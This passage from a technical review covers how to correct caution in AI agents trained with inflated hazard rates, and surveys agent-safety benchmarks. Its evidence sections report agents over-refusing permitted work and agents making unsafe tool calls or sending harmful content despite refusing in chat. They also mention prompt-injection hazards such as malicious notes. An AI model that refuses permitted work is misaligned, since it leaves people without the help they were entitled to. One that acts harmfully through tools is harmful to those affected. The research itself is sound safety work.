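$$\frac{Q_{\text{use}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{train}}(s,a)}{\tau}$$

An amount that is the same for every action in a situation makes no difference, because the probabilities still have to sum to one. A fixed offset δ(*a*) therefore gives exactly the right policy only if

$$Q_{\text{use}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{train}}(s,a)=\tau\,\delta(a)+c(s)$$

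in every situation the agent can reach. The term *c*(*s*) may vary freely. The part of the correction that favours one action over another may not.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) derives this difference for two tasks that differ only in their transition probabilities, as when a developer raises the hazard rate. The difference is a value function with its own Bellman equation. Its reward at each step is the change in the expected value of the next situation when the real probabilities replace the training ones. If a hazard ends the maintenance agent's job with nothing, that reward is 4.9% (0.05 − 0.001) of the value the trained agent places on continuing safely to the next step. Handing the job back earns no such reward, because it ends the job. The correction for "continue"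 therefore builds up over the steps the agent may still take and varies with the agent's position in the job.

Some existing methods learn this kind of correction as a function of the situation. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) and *MEReQ* (2024) build on residual Q-learning, which starts from an old Boltzmann policy and learns the difference between the old and new value functions without needing the old reward. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) describes a small grid world where an agent had to combine two earlier tasks whose rewards overlapped only in the top right corner. The best policy was to go to that corner. Methods that combined the old action values directly did not find this policy, but adding a learned correction that varied by situation recovered it. These methods deal with new rewards, not new hazard rates, but Adamczyk and colleagues' result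 has the same form for both.

### Two situations that no constant can satisfy

A developer may not need to match every probability, as long as the agent's top choice is right. A fixed offset can still fail to meet this weaker requirement.

Suppose the agent decides at the start whether to complete the earlier job, which earns 1 if the agent finishes it and 0.5 if the agent hands it back. A 50-step job is 95% safe in real use, so the agent should take it on. But the enriched agent values it at 0.077, so the developer must add at least 0.423 to the value of "continue" before the agent will begin.

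In another job, the agent can see a hazard, such as a failing disk, and continuing would succeed only one time in ten. Suppose enrichment made failing disks more common in training but didn't change what happens when the agent meets one, so this chance is the same in training and in use. The agent correctly values continuing at 0.1 and hands the job back. If the developer adds more than 0.4 to "continue", the agent will carry on anyway. No constant offset works, because it would have to be at least 0.423 and at most 0.4.

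The enriched agent ranks the safe job (0.077) below the visible hazard (0.1), and adding the same amount to both cannot reverse the order. Whether any fixed offset works depends on how long the jobs are. If none is longer than 44 steps, an offset just under 0.4 makes the agent act correctly in both situations. For a 200-step job, the offset would have to be 0.49996, and the agent would then continue at any visible hazard with more than a 0.004% chance of success.

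These are the values of carrying on to the end. An agent trained by Q-learning needs a much smaller offset, because it values "continue" only 0.025 less than handing back, whether the job has 50 steps or 2,000. An offset of 0.03 would make it start the 50-step job without making it continue at the failing disk. But it would also make the agent start the 2,000-step job, which has only a 13.5% chance of success in real use. No constant offset can make the agent start the 50-step job and hand back the 2,000-step one, as it should, because the gap is the same for both.

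A single offset chosen as a compromise between situations that need different corrections can do badly in all of them. Suppose the first agent follows a Boltzmann policy with a temperature of 0.1. It starts the safe 50-step job 1.4% of the time, when the best policy would start it 98.9% of the time. To close that gap, the developer has to add 8.74 to the score for "continue" (the difference in value divided by the temperature). At the failing disk, where the right correction is zero, the same offset raises the chance of continuing from 1.8% to 99.1%. Half that offset leaves the agent choosing almost at random in both situations, with a 54% chance of starting the job and a 59% chance of continuing at the disk.

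*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) derives a general formula for such compromises in a different setting, where the penalty for a correction grows with the square of its size. The best shared correction is the average of the ideal ones, and the loss from sharing it is proportional to their variance. The loss is zero only if the ideal correction is the same everywhere. Averaging is risky when dangerous cases are rare. If failing disks accounted for 1% of the agent's decisions and safe 50-step jobs for the rest, the average correction would be 8.65, and the agent would continue at 99% of the failing disks. A developer who tuned the offset on ordinary work could easily end up with a similar value, because safe jobs would dominate the average.

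### One bias vector for a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a logit for every possible next token. Many providers let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) asked how much a customer could improve a model by adding the same bias vector, with one number per token, at every step of every response. This vector is a fixed offset, with tokens as the actions. They wanted to adapt models that customers cannot retrain, and did not study danger or base rates.

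Their starting point is a model that maximises its expected reward minus τ times its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved. The best such model adds a correction to the logit of each token *y*:

$$\log Z(x,\text{prefix},y),\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\tau}\big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, the prefix is the text written so far, and *r* is the reward for the finished response. The average is over the ways in which the original model might finish the response after writing *y*. The ideal correction therefore depends on the whole prefix, much as the maintenance agent's correction depends on its position in the job. One bias vector δ reproduces the best model exactly if

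$$\log Z(x,\text{prefix},y)=\delta(y)+c(x,\text{prefix})$$

for every prompt and every prefix the model can reach. This is the factorisation condition, and it has the same form as the condition on the two value functions.

Cohen and colleagues also bound the loss when the condition holds only approximately. Suppose that at every prefix, after the best choice of *c*, the vector of ideal corrections lies within a distance ε of δ. If rewards lie between 0 and *R* and responses have *T* tokens, the gain in expected reward over the original model is at least

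$$\frac{V_0}{R}\left(1-e^{-R/\tau}\right)-R\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{T}{8}}$$

where *V*<sub>0</sub> is the variance of the original model's reward on a prompt, averaged over prompts. The first term is a guaranteed gain from the ideal correction, and the second is the most that the fixed vector can cost. To derive the cost, they show that an error of ε in the logits produces a KL divergence of at most ε²/4 per step. These divergences add up to at most *T*ε²/4 over the response. Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference in the probability of any set of responses to ε√(*T*/8), and the expected reward can differ by at most *R* times that.

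With *R* = 1 and ε = 0.1, the cost term is 0.25 at 50 steps and 0.5 at 200. A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so by 50 steps the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. The derivation of the cost term uses only the distance between two sets of scores, so it should also apply to an offset on an enriched policy. For the safe job and the failing disk at a temperature of 0.1, ε is at least about 3.1, so the cost term exceeds the reward's entire range after one step.

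An upper bound on the loss does not prove that any loss occurs, because the errors might cancel or fall in situations that the agent seldom reaches. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves an exact result for the objective of reward minus τ times the KL divergence from a reference policy. A policy's shortfall on this objective equals τ times its expected KL divergence from the best policy, summed over the steps it takes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the same identity for language-model generation. On this measure, a wrong offset causes a loss in every situation that the agent reaches, and only in those. Each time the agent with 8.74 added to "continue" meets the failing disk, it loses 0.39 points.

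In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, a fixed vector estimated from the model's own sampled responses and their rewards helped a little. On 5,000 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH, it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 30.3% to 33.1%. On the science benchmark GPQA, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but this was only three more correct answers on a 45-question test. Fine-tuning the model's weights reached 31.1% on the same questions. The experiments don't test the bound, which assumes a limited range of rewards, because the accuracy experiments scored a wrong answer as minus infinity.

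The vector mostly learned habits useful in any solution. It raised the scores of digits, mathematical formatting and the marker that ends a response, and lowered the scores of words such as "Lesson" and "Question" that tend to begin irrelevant text. It could not supply the reasoning for a particular problem. A vector trained with a reward for short responses instead reduced the Llama model's average length on MATH from 941 tokens to 864, while fine-tuning reduced it to 466. That vector strongly suppressed the word "Check", although checking an answer is sometimes worthwhile. A developer who subtracted a constant from a maintenance agent's score for "check" would similarly risk losing useful checks along with wasteful ones.

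### Where a single number works

If an agent makes only one decision per episode, errors can't build up over later steps. Suppose it must decide whether to delete one folder at the earlier stakes (1 point gained or 100 lost), and that half of the training folders but only 1% of real ones are live. The agent should delete only if the real probability that the folder is live is below 1 in 101, which corresponds to 49.7% in the enriched training data. At that probability the agent values deletion at −49.2, so adding 49.2 to the value of "delete" makes its top choice right whatever clues it has seen.

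A fixed offset works only if the stakes are the same in every case. If the chore were worth 2 points instead of 1, the offset would have to be 65.8. The agent's scores must also still reflect the risk, which training for reward alone does not guarantee.

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) built such a decision into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training it to begin each response with a marker showing whether it would refuse or answer. A developer can then change the refusal rate without retraining, by setting a threshold on the refusal marker's probability or adding a constant to its logit. They tested the model on 1,000 requests it should refuse and 379 similar ones it should answer, and measured its F1 score, which is high only when the model refuses most of the requests it should and few others. In a version with a separate refusal marker for each of five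 kinds of request, lowering the threshold to 0.1 for two of the markers raised the score from 0.935 to 0.946. Adding 4 to those two markers' logits instead raised it to 0.943.

A single threshold for all kinds of request did worse. In the version with only one refusal marker, lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 13% to 23% without improving the F1 score. The first token also doesn't always determine whether the model refuses. In a test at the normal settings, 46 of the 323 responses that began with the marker for answering were refusals. An offset on the first token can't prevent these, and a maintenance agent has many more chances to change course after it has accepted a job.

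A constant can also work over many steps if the factorisation condition holds, as it does in the earlier example if every step carries the same risk. The penalty there is 0.01 for a check and 1 for a hazard. At the training rate of 5%, checking is better than not checking by 0.04 at every step. At the real rate of 0.1%, it is worse by 0.009. Adding 0.049 to "don't check" corrects the agent exactly, because the rest of the job is worth the same whichever it chooses. Few real jobs are this uniform. If the agent reports a belief about a danger that is fixed from the start, one constant also corrects that belief, but not the agent's preferences among actions.

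The developer can sometimes adjust the reward just once, before training. Suppose enrichment multiplies the probability of every hazard by 50 and changes nothing else, and each hazard carries a fixed penalty without affecting the rest of the job. Dividing the penalty by 50 then gives every action the same expected reward as in real use, so the agent learns the right values. In the checking example, the penalty falls from 1 to 0.02. The expected penalty from an undetected hazard is then 0.001 per step in training, as it is in real use, and the agent learns not to check.

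These requirements are strict. No simulator can multiply a risk above 2% by 50, because the result would exceed 100%. If hazards leave clues, the probability of danger rises by a smaller factor where the clues are strong. If a hazard ends the job, the loss is the value of the remaining work, which varies, so no fixed penalty can represent it. The factor may also differ between situations. *FIRE* (2022) trains a policy for placing backups of online services. It raises the probability of server failures in a simulator and corrects for this by importance sampling during training instead of rescaling a penalty.

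Rescaling the penalty after training is much harder. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for finishing a job, loses 1 point for each hazard without the job ending, and earns 0.5 for handing the job back. A 50-step job is worth 0.95 in real use but −1.5 to the enriched agent, so the developer would have to add at least 2 to the score for "continue". Another job has no hazards but is worth only 0.1 because the agent lacks a permission and will probably fail. Adding more than 0.4 would make the agent continue that job when it should hand it back, so no fixed offset works for both. Training with the penalty divided by 50 would have given the right value for each job. After training, each score combines gains and penalties in one number, and the developer would have to separate them to shrink only the penalties. The scores also depend on later actions that the agent chose under the old penalty.

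Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, rescale a reward after training by running two models side by side. At each token they compute

$$\lambda\,h_{\text{trained}}+(1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{reference}}$$

where *h* stands for a model's logits and λ is the factor by which they want to scale the reward. The correction is a difference between the two models' scores, so it changes with the text. The method doubles the time and memory needed to generate a response. The underlying formula is exact for the probabilities of whole responses but only approximate token by token. To divide just the danger penalty by 50, a developer would set λ to 0.02 and use as the reference a second agent, trained on the same tasks without the penalty.

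Another option is to train the agent to be adjustable. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a policy that takes the permitted level of safety cost as an input, so a developer can change that level during deployment without retraining.

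## Evidence from language-model agents

No study found so far varies only the base rate of danger in an agent's training and follows the effect through a long task. The closest experiments change the mix of safety examples, which alters what the agent learns to do as well as how often it expects danger. Others compare finished models whose training data is unpublished. These studies show fairly well when language-model agents are too cautious or not cautious enough, but the link to base rates is an inference.

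### Changing the mix of safety examples

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, came closest to such a study. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce SCOPE, an agent that operates a desktop computer from screenshots. Of their 2,740 training trajectories, 2,199 (80%) show ordinary tasks done well. Another 460 (17%) show the agent avoiding a hazard and then finishing the task. The remaining 81 (3%) show it refusing because the instruction was harmful or there was no safe way to finish.

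The researchers made the 460 trajectories by adding hazards to ordinary tasks without changing the tasks' goals. The hazards included deceptive pop-ups, imitation websites and notes containing malicious instructions. Safe and hazardous examples therefore share the same applications and goals, so differences in style are less likely to be a proxy for danger. The 81 refusals have no such counterparts because the researchers curated them separately by hand.

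The researchers then trained the same model on different mixes for the same number of steps. They measured success on 361 ordinary desktop tasks and attack avoidance on 300 tasks in which a harmless-sounding instruction could lead to harm.

| Training mix | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and safe continuation | 53.2% | 13.0% |
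| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Adding the 81 refusals to the other two kinds of example raised attack avoidance from 13.0% to 66.3%. This is probably weak evidence about base rates, because the data contained no other examples of refusing. The agent therefore learned a new action from them as well as how often to take it.

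Replacing the examples of safe continuation with more refusals left avoidance at 66.7% but cut success on ordinary tasks from 49.7% to 43.2%. Because that swap changed two things at once, a cleaner comparison is between the two mixes that contain refusals but no safe continuation. Extra refusals there lowered ordinary success by 5.3 percentage points and did not improve safety, as one would expect from too many dangerous tasks in training. However, the difference is only about 19 tasks and the researchers list a single random seed, so chance could account for some of it. The success rate also doesn't separate refusals of harmless tasks from worse performance on them, and the avoidance score counts refusals, safe completions and accidental failures alike.

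Larger amounts of safety data can do more damage to an agent's ability to use tools for harmless tasks. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on AgentAlign, 18,749 examples that mix refusals of harmful requests with harmless tool use. The model's safety rate on their own tests rose from 44% to 91%. But its accuracy on BFCL, a benchmark of harmless multi-step tool use, fell from 64% to 17%, and they report that it largely stopped calling tools. They tried only one mix, so they could not tell how much of the fall came from the share of harmful requests.

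The same safety training can also make one model refuse fewer harmless tasks and another refuse more. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained three models on a shared collection of harmful and harmless tasks to plan, check for danger, and then act or refuse. Refusals of harmless tasks fell from 43% to 19% in Phi-4, but rose from 13% to 23% in Qwen3-4B and from 13% to 15% in Qwen2.5-7B. The gap between the highest and lowest rates therefore shrank from 30 points to 8. Refusal rates on harmful tasks also converged, from a range of 74–94% to 87–89%.

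One would expect convergence if each model took its level of caution from the shared training data. However, GPT-4o and GPT-5, which received only the plan-and-check procedure, refused 19% and 24% of harmless tasks, so the procedure itself may set the level of caution.

### Four versions of the same task

An agent that fails a harmless task may have refused it or may not know how to do it. To tell these apart, *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses four versions of each task, which share the same tools and general workflow but differ in whether the task looks risky and whether it is permitted. One set of versions, for example, concerns a $50,000 invoice in a company's budget log.

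| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Looks routine | Add a mock invoice to a log in a test environment | Add an "adjusted" invoice before an audit and upload the log to the real financial system |
| Looks risky | "Inject" a "fabricated" invoice into a log that stays in an isolated test environment | Add a falsified invoice and upload the log to mislead auditors |

The researchers ran 17 systems on 1,000 such sets, and a language model judged each trajectory for helpfulness and dangerous tool calls. The most important of the four versions are permitted tasks that look risky and forbidden tasks that look routine.

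GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the routine-looking forbidden actions but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking permitted tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 blocked 99.9% and completed 40.4%. Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5's block rate while completing 58.7% of the permitted tasks, so a system can be as safe as GPT-5.5 without over-refusing as much. When 16 of the 17 systems failed a matched pair, they most often failed only the permitted task.

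The best evidence that caution causes these failures comes from two versions of one model. Qwen3.8-27B blocked 97.4% of the forbidden actions and completed 37.1% of the permitted tasks. A variant with its refusals removed blocked 66.4% of the forbidden actions and completed 90.2% of the permitted tasks. The model can evidently do the permitted tasks, so most of the ordinary version's failures on them are probably due to caution.

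Smaller differences between systems are less reliable. When two people rated the same trajectory for helpfulness on a four-point scale, they gave the same score only half the time, and a one-point disagreement can turn a pass into a fail. Completion rates also depend on the program that runs the model. GPT-5.5 completed 36.6% of the permitted tasks in OpenClaw, an agent program that pushes the model to keep using tools until it finishes, and 28.1% in Codex, a program for coding work. Safety on the forbidden tasks was about 99% in both.

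### A module that revises the agent's reasoning

Yang and colleagues also built a correction that takes the trajectory into account. Before each action, the agent writes a short thought about what to do next. A separate 14-billion-parameter Qwen model receives that thought, along with the instruction, the tool names, and the earlier thoughts and observations, and can rewrite the thought. The agent, otherwise unchanged, then chooses its action based on the revised version.

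The training examples for this module cover both kinds of mistake. The target redirects thoughts that were heading towards harm and returns the agent to the task when it was about to refuse permitted work. Thoughts that were already safe and useful stay as they are.

In ten systems, the module raised completion of risky-looking permitted tasks by 18.2 points on average and safety on routine-looking forbidden tasks by 5.4 points. Completion rose in all ten. The researchers compared the module with three alternatives on four of the models. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of risky-looking permitted tasks completed, then the percentage of routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely.

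| Agent | No module | Untrained module | Thought-Aligner | GuardAgent | Trained module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 / 99.5 | 46.7 / 87.6 | 32.6 / 99.7 | 18.2 / 99.9 | 57.8 / 99.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6 / 91.2 | 56.4 / 89.7 | 51.6 / 95.2 | 36.4 / 98.9 | 58.9 / 95.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7 / 87.2 | 38.9 / 88.6 | 45.3 / 90.7 | 26.0 / 94.6 | 55.6 / 97.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 38.5 / 83.5 | 41.9 / 83.9 | 37.3 / 88.7 | 26.8 / 91.9 | 50.8 / 94.1 |

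Thought-Aligner is an earlier module that rewrites thoughts to make them safer, and GuardAgent writes a program that checks each proposed tool call. GuardAgent gave good protection but improved performance on permitted tasks little or not at all, and it made over-refusal worse with GPT-5.5 and Nemotron. Results with the untrained module isolate the effect of having a second model rewrite the thoughts. For GPT-5.5, this raised completion by 18 points but lowered safety by 12 points. Training the module recovered the lost safety and raised completion by another 11 points.

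Safety on the forbidden tasks fell slightly in two of the ten systems, by 0.2 points for Kimi K3 and by 0.7 for GPT-5.5 inside OpenClaw. GPT-5.5's overall safety, measured across all four task versions, fell further, from 99.4% to 95.5%. Its score on routine-looking forbidden tasks didn't change, so the drop must come from the other versions. Qwen3.8-27B's overall safety also fell, by 0.4 points.

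The training tasks came from a separate pool but had the same four-version design as the test tasks, so the module may have partly learned wording typical of the software that generated them. For example, it might have learned that a task is permitted when alarming verbs appear alongside a mention of a sandbox. Real users seldom write that way, so the gains could be smaller in practice.

### An inflated prior or misleading cues

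The over-refusal in these tests has two possible explanations. The models may overestimate danger in general, as enrichment would cause them to do. Or they may rely on surface cues, such as alarming words, and so misjudge which requests are dangerous. Only the second problem would change how a model ranks requests by risk.

The two Qwen versions seem to differ in general caution. Removing refusals multiplied the odds of completing a risky-looking permitted task by about 16, and the odds of a dangerous action on a routine-looking forbidden task by about 19. On the log-odds scale, these are shifts of 2.7 and 2.9, close to the equal shifts that a change of prior would produce. Yang and colleagues similarly describe current safety mechanisms as largely a "global caution control". But the shifts are averages over many tasks, and a different threshold for acting would produce the same pattern as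 a different prior.

The models' decisions also don't depend on alarming words alone. If they did, the models would be more likely to block risky-looking permitted tasks than routine-looking forbidden ones, but mostly they were more likely to block the forbidden ones. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested the parts of a request separately by giving seven models harmful requests that each included a web address and recording whether the model called a tool to fetch the page. Replacing the requested operation with a neutral phrase changed the rate of tool calls by 19 points on average, compared with 8 points for replacing the topic. The operation therefore mattered more than the topic, although the effect was reversed in one of the seven models.

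Some errors nevertheless involve misreading the request. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek V4 Flash was told to "penetrate" a school's bulletin system and publish an item celebrating a student's achievements. It refused, citing the word "penetrate" among its reasons. Given a forbidden version of the task that sounded routine, it wrote a bulletin about the student based on cultural stereotypes and sent it to the class list and a public forum. Changing the prior could not correct both mistakes, because the model treated the harmless request as the more dangerous one. Yang and colleagues chose this example to demonstrate their module, so it doesn't indicate how often such reversals happen.

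The module's overall results are stronger evidence. It improved both scores in seven of the ten systems. In Qwen3.8-27B, it multiplied the odds of completing a permitted task by 2.6 and more than halved the odds of a dangerous action on a forbidden task. As the previous section explains, a fixed offset on the score for acting would have raised both odds or lowered both.

Training can also reduce both kinds of error. Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, argue that a single safety reward often teaches agents to refuse broadly. They had agents propose repairs to their own failed trajectories and kept only repairs that passed separate checks, including one for over-refusal. In five models, the rate of successful attacks fell by 24 to 27 points and the rate of broad refusals by 2 to 4 points.

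Both explanations are probably partly right, and they are hard to separate. Suppose a word such as "inject" is 20 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. A request containing it is then 95% likely to be harmful if half of all requests are, but only 2% likely if one in 1,000 is. A model trained on the balanced mix would seem to overreact to the word when harmful requests are rare, even if it had correctly learned how strongly the word indicates harm and only its prior was wrong.

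The benchmark can't show how cautious an agent should be in real use, because half its tasks are forbidden, a far larger share than in ordinary office work.

### Caution that depends on the conversation so far

A model's refusal rate can change within a single session. Sun and colleagues filled the conversation history with up to 20 harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, and then gave the agent ordinary tasks. After 20 refusals, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of the ordinary tasks, compared with none at the start. Llama-3.3-70B went from 0.6% to 12.8%, Qwen3.5-9B from none to 6.8%, and the smaller Gemma 4 model from 15.7% to 20.8%. The rate barely changed for two models. Qwen3-30B reached 0.8%, and the larger Gemma 4 model went from 0.8% to 1.8%.

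Reasonable inference could explain some of this. Twenty harmful requests in a row are good evidence that the user is malicious, so an agent unsure of the base rate should raise its estimate. It should likewise become less cautious after a run of harmless tasks. Yet after 20 harmless tasks, all seven models handled harmful requests more safely. The safety rate rose from 5.7% to 57.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 82.9% to 91.8% in the larger Gemma 4.

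A high learned hazard rate could produce this pattern, because it makes an agent more suspicious as uneventful steps pass. Llama-3.3-70B's results fit this explanation, since its safety rate rose from 24% to 57% even when the earlier turns were empty, but Qwen3-30B's rate fell from 60% to 50% under the same condition. Growing suspicion should also have made the models worse at harmless work, but their average scores on two tool-use benchmarks hardly changed after ordinary tasks. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that ordinary tasks gradually activate an "agent persona" in which the model is more careful.

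Earlier refusals don't reliably make a model safer either. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly harmful tasks, 20 refusals in the history lowered Qwen3-30B's safety rate from 63% to 22%. The same model had hardly over-refused. The refusals seem to have disrupted its behaviour other than by raising its estimate of danger.

Conversation history also has mixed effects in tests that don't focus on tool use. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one earlier harmless exchange made all nine models tested less likely to comply with a later request. An earlier refusal made seven of them less likely to comply and the two largest Claude Opus models more likely. Because only the harmless exchange was related to the later request, the comparison can't separate the effect of a refusal from that of a change of subject.

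These results make it harder for developers to choose a correction, because one tuned on the first request of a session may be wrong by the twentieth, and the direction of the error may depend on the model.

### Refusing in text and in tool calls

Models can also act unsafely on requests they would refuse in chat. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the same harmful requests in plain chat and with tools available. For the requests each model refused in chat, they counted how often it made an unsafe tool call when it had tools. They identified unsafe calls with fixed rules that flagged, for example, a missing authorisation or a request for protected data.

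| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after a chat refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% |

Refusal rates in chat poorly predicted how models behaved with tools. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to go ahead when it had tools. Command-R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

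The tool versions also mentioned specific tools in their wording, so the availability of tools may not explain the whole gap. The researchers recorded single calls without executing them and used no frontier models.

Other tests found gaps in the same direction. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that accept both images and text, and reports that tool use made every one of them fail to refuse more often, by 5.7 points on average. For Claude Opus 4.6, the failure rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), models refused harmful AgentHarm tasks less often when they had tools, and even less often when they had instructions to act.

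The model's chat replies and tool calls would agree more closely if the same estimate of danger and the same threshold governed both. A developer who saw too many refusals in chat and lowered the model's caution by a constant amount could make its tool calls, which were already less cautious, more dangerous.

Gupta and colleagues tried the opposite adjustment, strengthening refusal inside the network. They first found a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and on benign prompts. Activity along this direction was weaker in the tool setting in four of the five models, and in all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe tool calls. They then added a fixed amount of activity along this direction while the model responded.

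The constant mostly changed how often the models acted and had much less effect on how safely they acted. In Qwen, the strongest setting that still produced coherent text cut unsafe calls from 54% of harmful requests to 24%, but harmless tool use fell from 66% to 48%. In Mistral and Llama, preventing nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless ones. A gentler setting worked better in Mistral, reducing unsafe calls from 27% to 17% with no loss of harmless tool use. But wherever a model still called tools on more than a tenth of harmful prompts, more than half of its calls were unsafe.

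Nawal and colleagues found that a written refusal accompanied about a third of the harmful tool calls in their tests. The opposite mismatch also occurred when Mistral-7B called the tool for only 8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67%, mostly from information learned in training. Still, written refusals and tool use are partly linked. When the researchers trained models only on plain-text refusals, harmful tool calls became less common in three combinations of model and training recipe that kept their harmless tool use, although some remained.

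## Reweighting the training data

If the developer can retrain the agent, the data can stay enriched as long as each example is weighted so that it counts in proportion to how often it would occur in real use. This importance weight is the example's probability under the deployment distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. If half of a classifier's training cases but only 1% of real ones are dangerous, each dangerous case gets a weight of 0.02 and each safe one a weight of 1.98. For an agent, an example can be a whole trajectory, and its weight is then a product with one factor for each step.

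### The weight of a trajectory

A trajectory's probability is the probability of its starting situation, multiplied at each step by the probability of the agent's action and the probability of what the environment does next. If the same policy runs in both environments, the action probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$w(\tau)=\frac{d_1^{\text{use}}(s_1)}{d_1^{\text{train}}(s_1)}\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P_{\text{use}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P_{\text{train}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}$$

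Suppose the developer's only change was to raise the hazard rate per step from 0.1% to 5%. The factor for each step is then 0.001/0.05, or 0.02, if a hazard arises and 0.999/0.95, or 1.052, if none does. A 50-step run has a weight of 12.4 with no hazards and 0.24 with one. The developer has to know when each hazard arose to calculate these weights, but a simulator can record this even when the agent can't see the hazard.

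Weighting the training data corrects the averages the agent learns from, while an offset only adjusts scores already learned from the wrong averages. In the earlier example, no fixed offset could make the agent both accept a safe 50-step job and hand back a job with a failing disk. The enriched agent valued the safe job at 0.077 because 7.7% of such jobs reached the end in training. If each of those successes counts 12.4 times, the average is 0.951, which is the job's real value. Enrichment did not change the outcomes at the failing disk, so successes and failures there carry the same weight and the value correctly stays at 0.1.

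Weights also correct beliefs that the developer cannot locate in the agent's memory. After 50 uninformative observations, danger has arisen in 92% of training episodes, but those episodes make up only 4.9% of the total weight. A network that minimises the weighted error therefore learns to act as if danger were 4.9% likely. Like a base-rate adjustment, weights cannot make up for dangers that are missing from the training data or unrealistic in it.

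### How much data remains

Weighted data are usually worth less than the same amount of unweighted data, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the average. Statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size. As a share of the actual sample, it is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]}$$

For the classifier, the effective sample size is 1/(0.5 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 1.98²), or 51%, of the actual sample size. The figure is also 51% for an agent whose developer enriches only the starting situations, however long its jobs are, because only one factor in each weight differs from 1.

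When the simulator draws a hazard independently at each step, the average squared weight for one step is 0.001²/0.05 + 0.999²/0.95, or 1.0505. For *n* steps, it is 1.0505<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Steps | Training runs without a hazard | Weight of such a run | Effective share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.05 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 1.65 | 61% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 12.4 | 8.5% |
| 100 | 0.59% | 153 | 0.72% |
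| 200 | 0.0035% | 23,400 | 0.0052%, or 1 in 19,000 |

The effective share is close to the share of runs without a hazard, since those runs have most of the total weight. With 10,000 training runs of 200 steps, there is a 70% chance that every run contains a hazard. The weighted estimate of the chance of finishing without a hazard is then zero. If exactly one run has no hazard, the estimate is 2.3, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the estimates average to the correct value, 0.82, but that is little use to a developer who runs it once.

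A training rate of 5% is too high for jobs this long. At the natural rate, 18% of 200-step jobs contain a hazard. Raising the rate to 0.35% per step would put a hazard in half of them and keep 70% of the data. A developer who plans to use trajectory weights should choose the enrichment based on the whole job rather than a single step.

The effective share can also be too pessimistic, because it describes averages that are not especially related to danger. Enriched data can estimate a quantity that depends mainly on rare disasters better than the same amount of natural data can.

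### Weighting one transition at a time

Frank and colleagues, whose telecommunications simulation came up earlier, avoid most of the product by weighting single transitions. In their two-part model, ε is the natural rate of the rare event. The simulator lets the developer replace it with another rate, ε̂, but what follows a rare or a normal event stays the same, and the developer need not know those probabilities. The weight is

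$$w=\begin{cases}\varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon & \text{if the rare event occurs}\\ (1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon) & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

After each step, the agent moves its estimate of *V*(*s*) towards *w*(*r* + γ*V*(*s′*)), where *r* is the reward and γ discounts later rewards. For the maintenance agent's job, which earns 1 if it finishes and 0 if a hazard strikes, the average target with *n* steps left is 0.95 × 1.052 × *V*<sub>*n*−1</sub>, or 0.999*V*<sub>*n*−1</sub>, which is the Bellman equation at the real hazard rate. A single update doesn't have to multiply the weights of the remaining steps, because *V*(*s′*) already includes their corrections. The algorithm can learn faster by also spreading an update back over earlier situations, but then it must multiply the weights of the steps in between.

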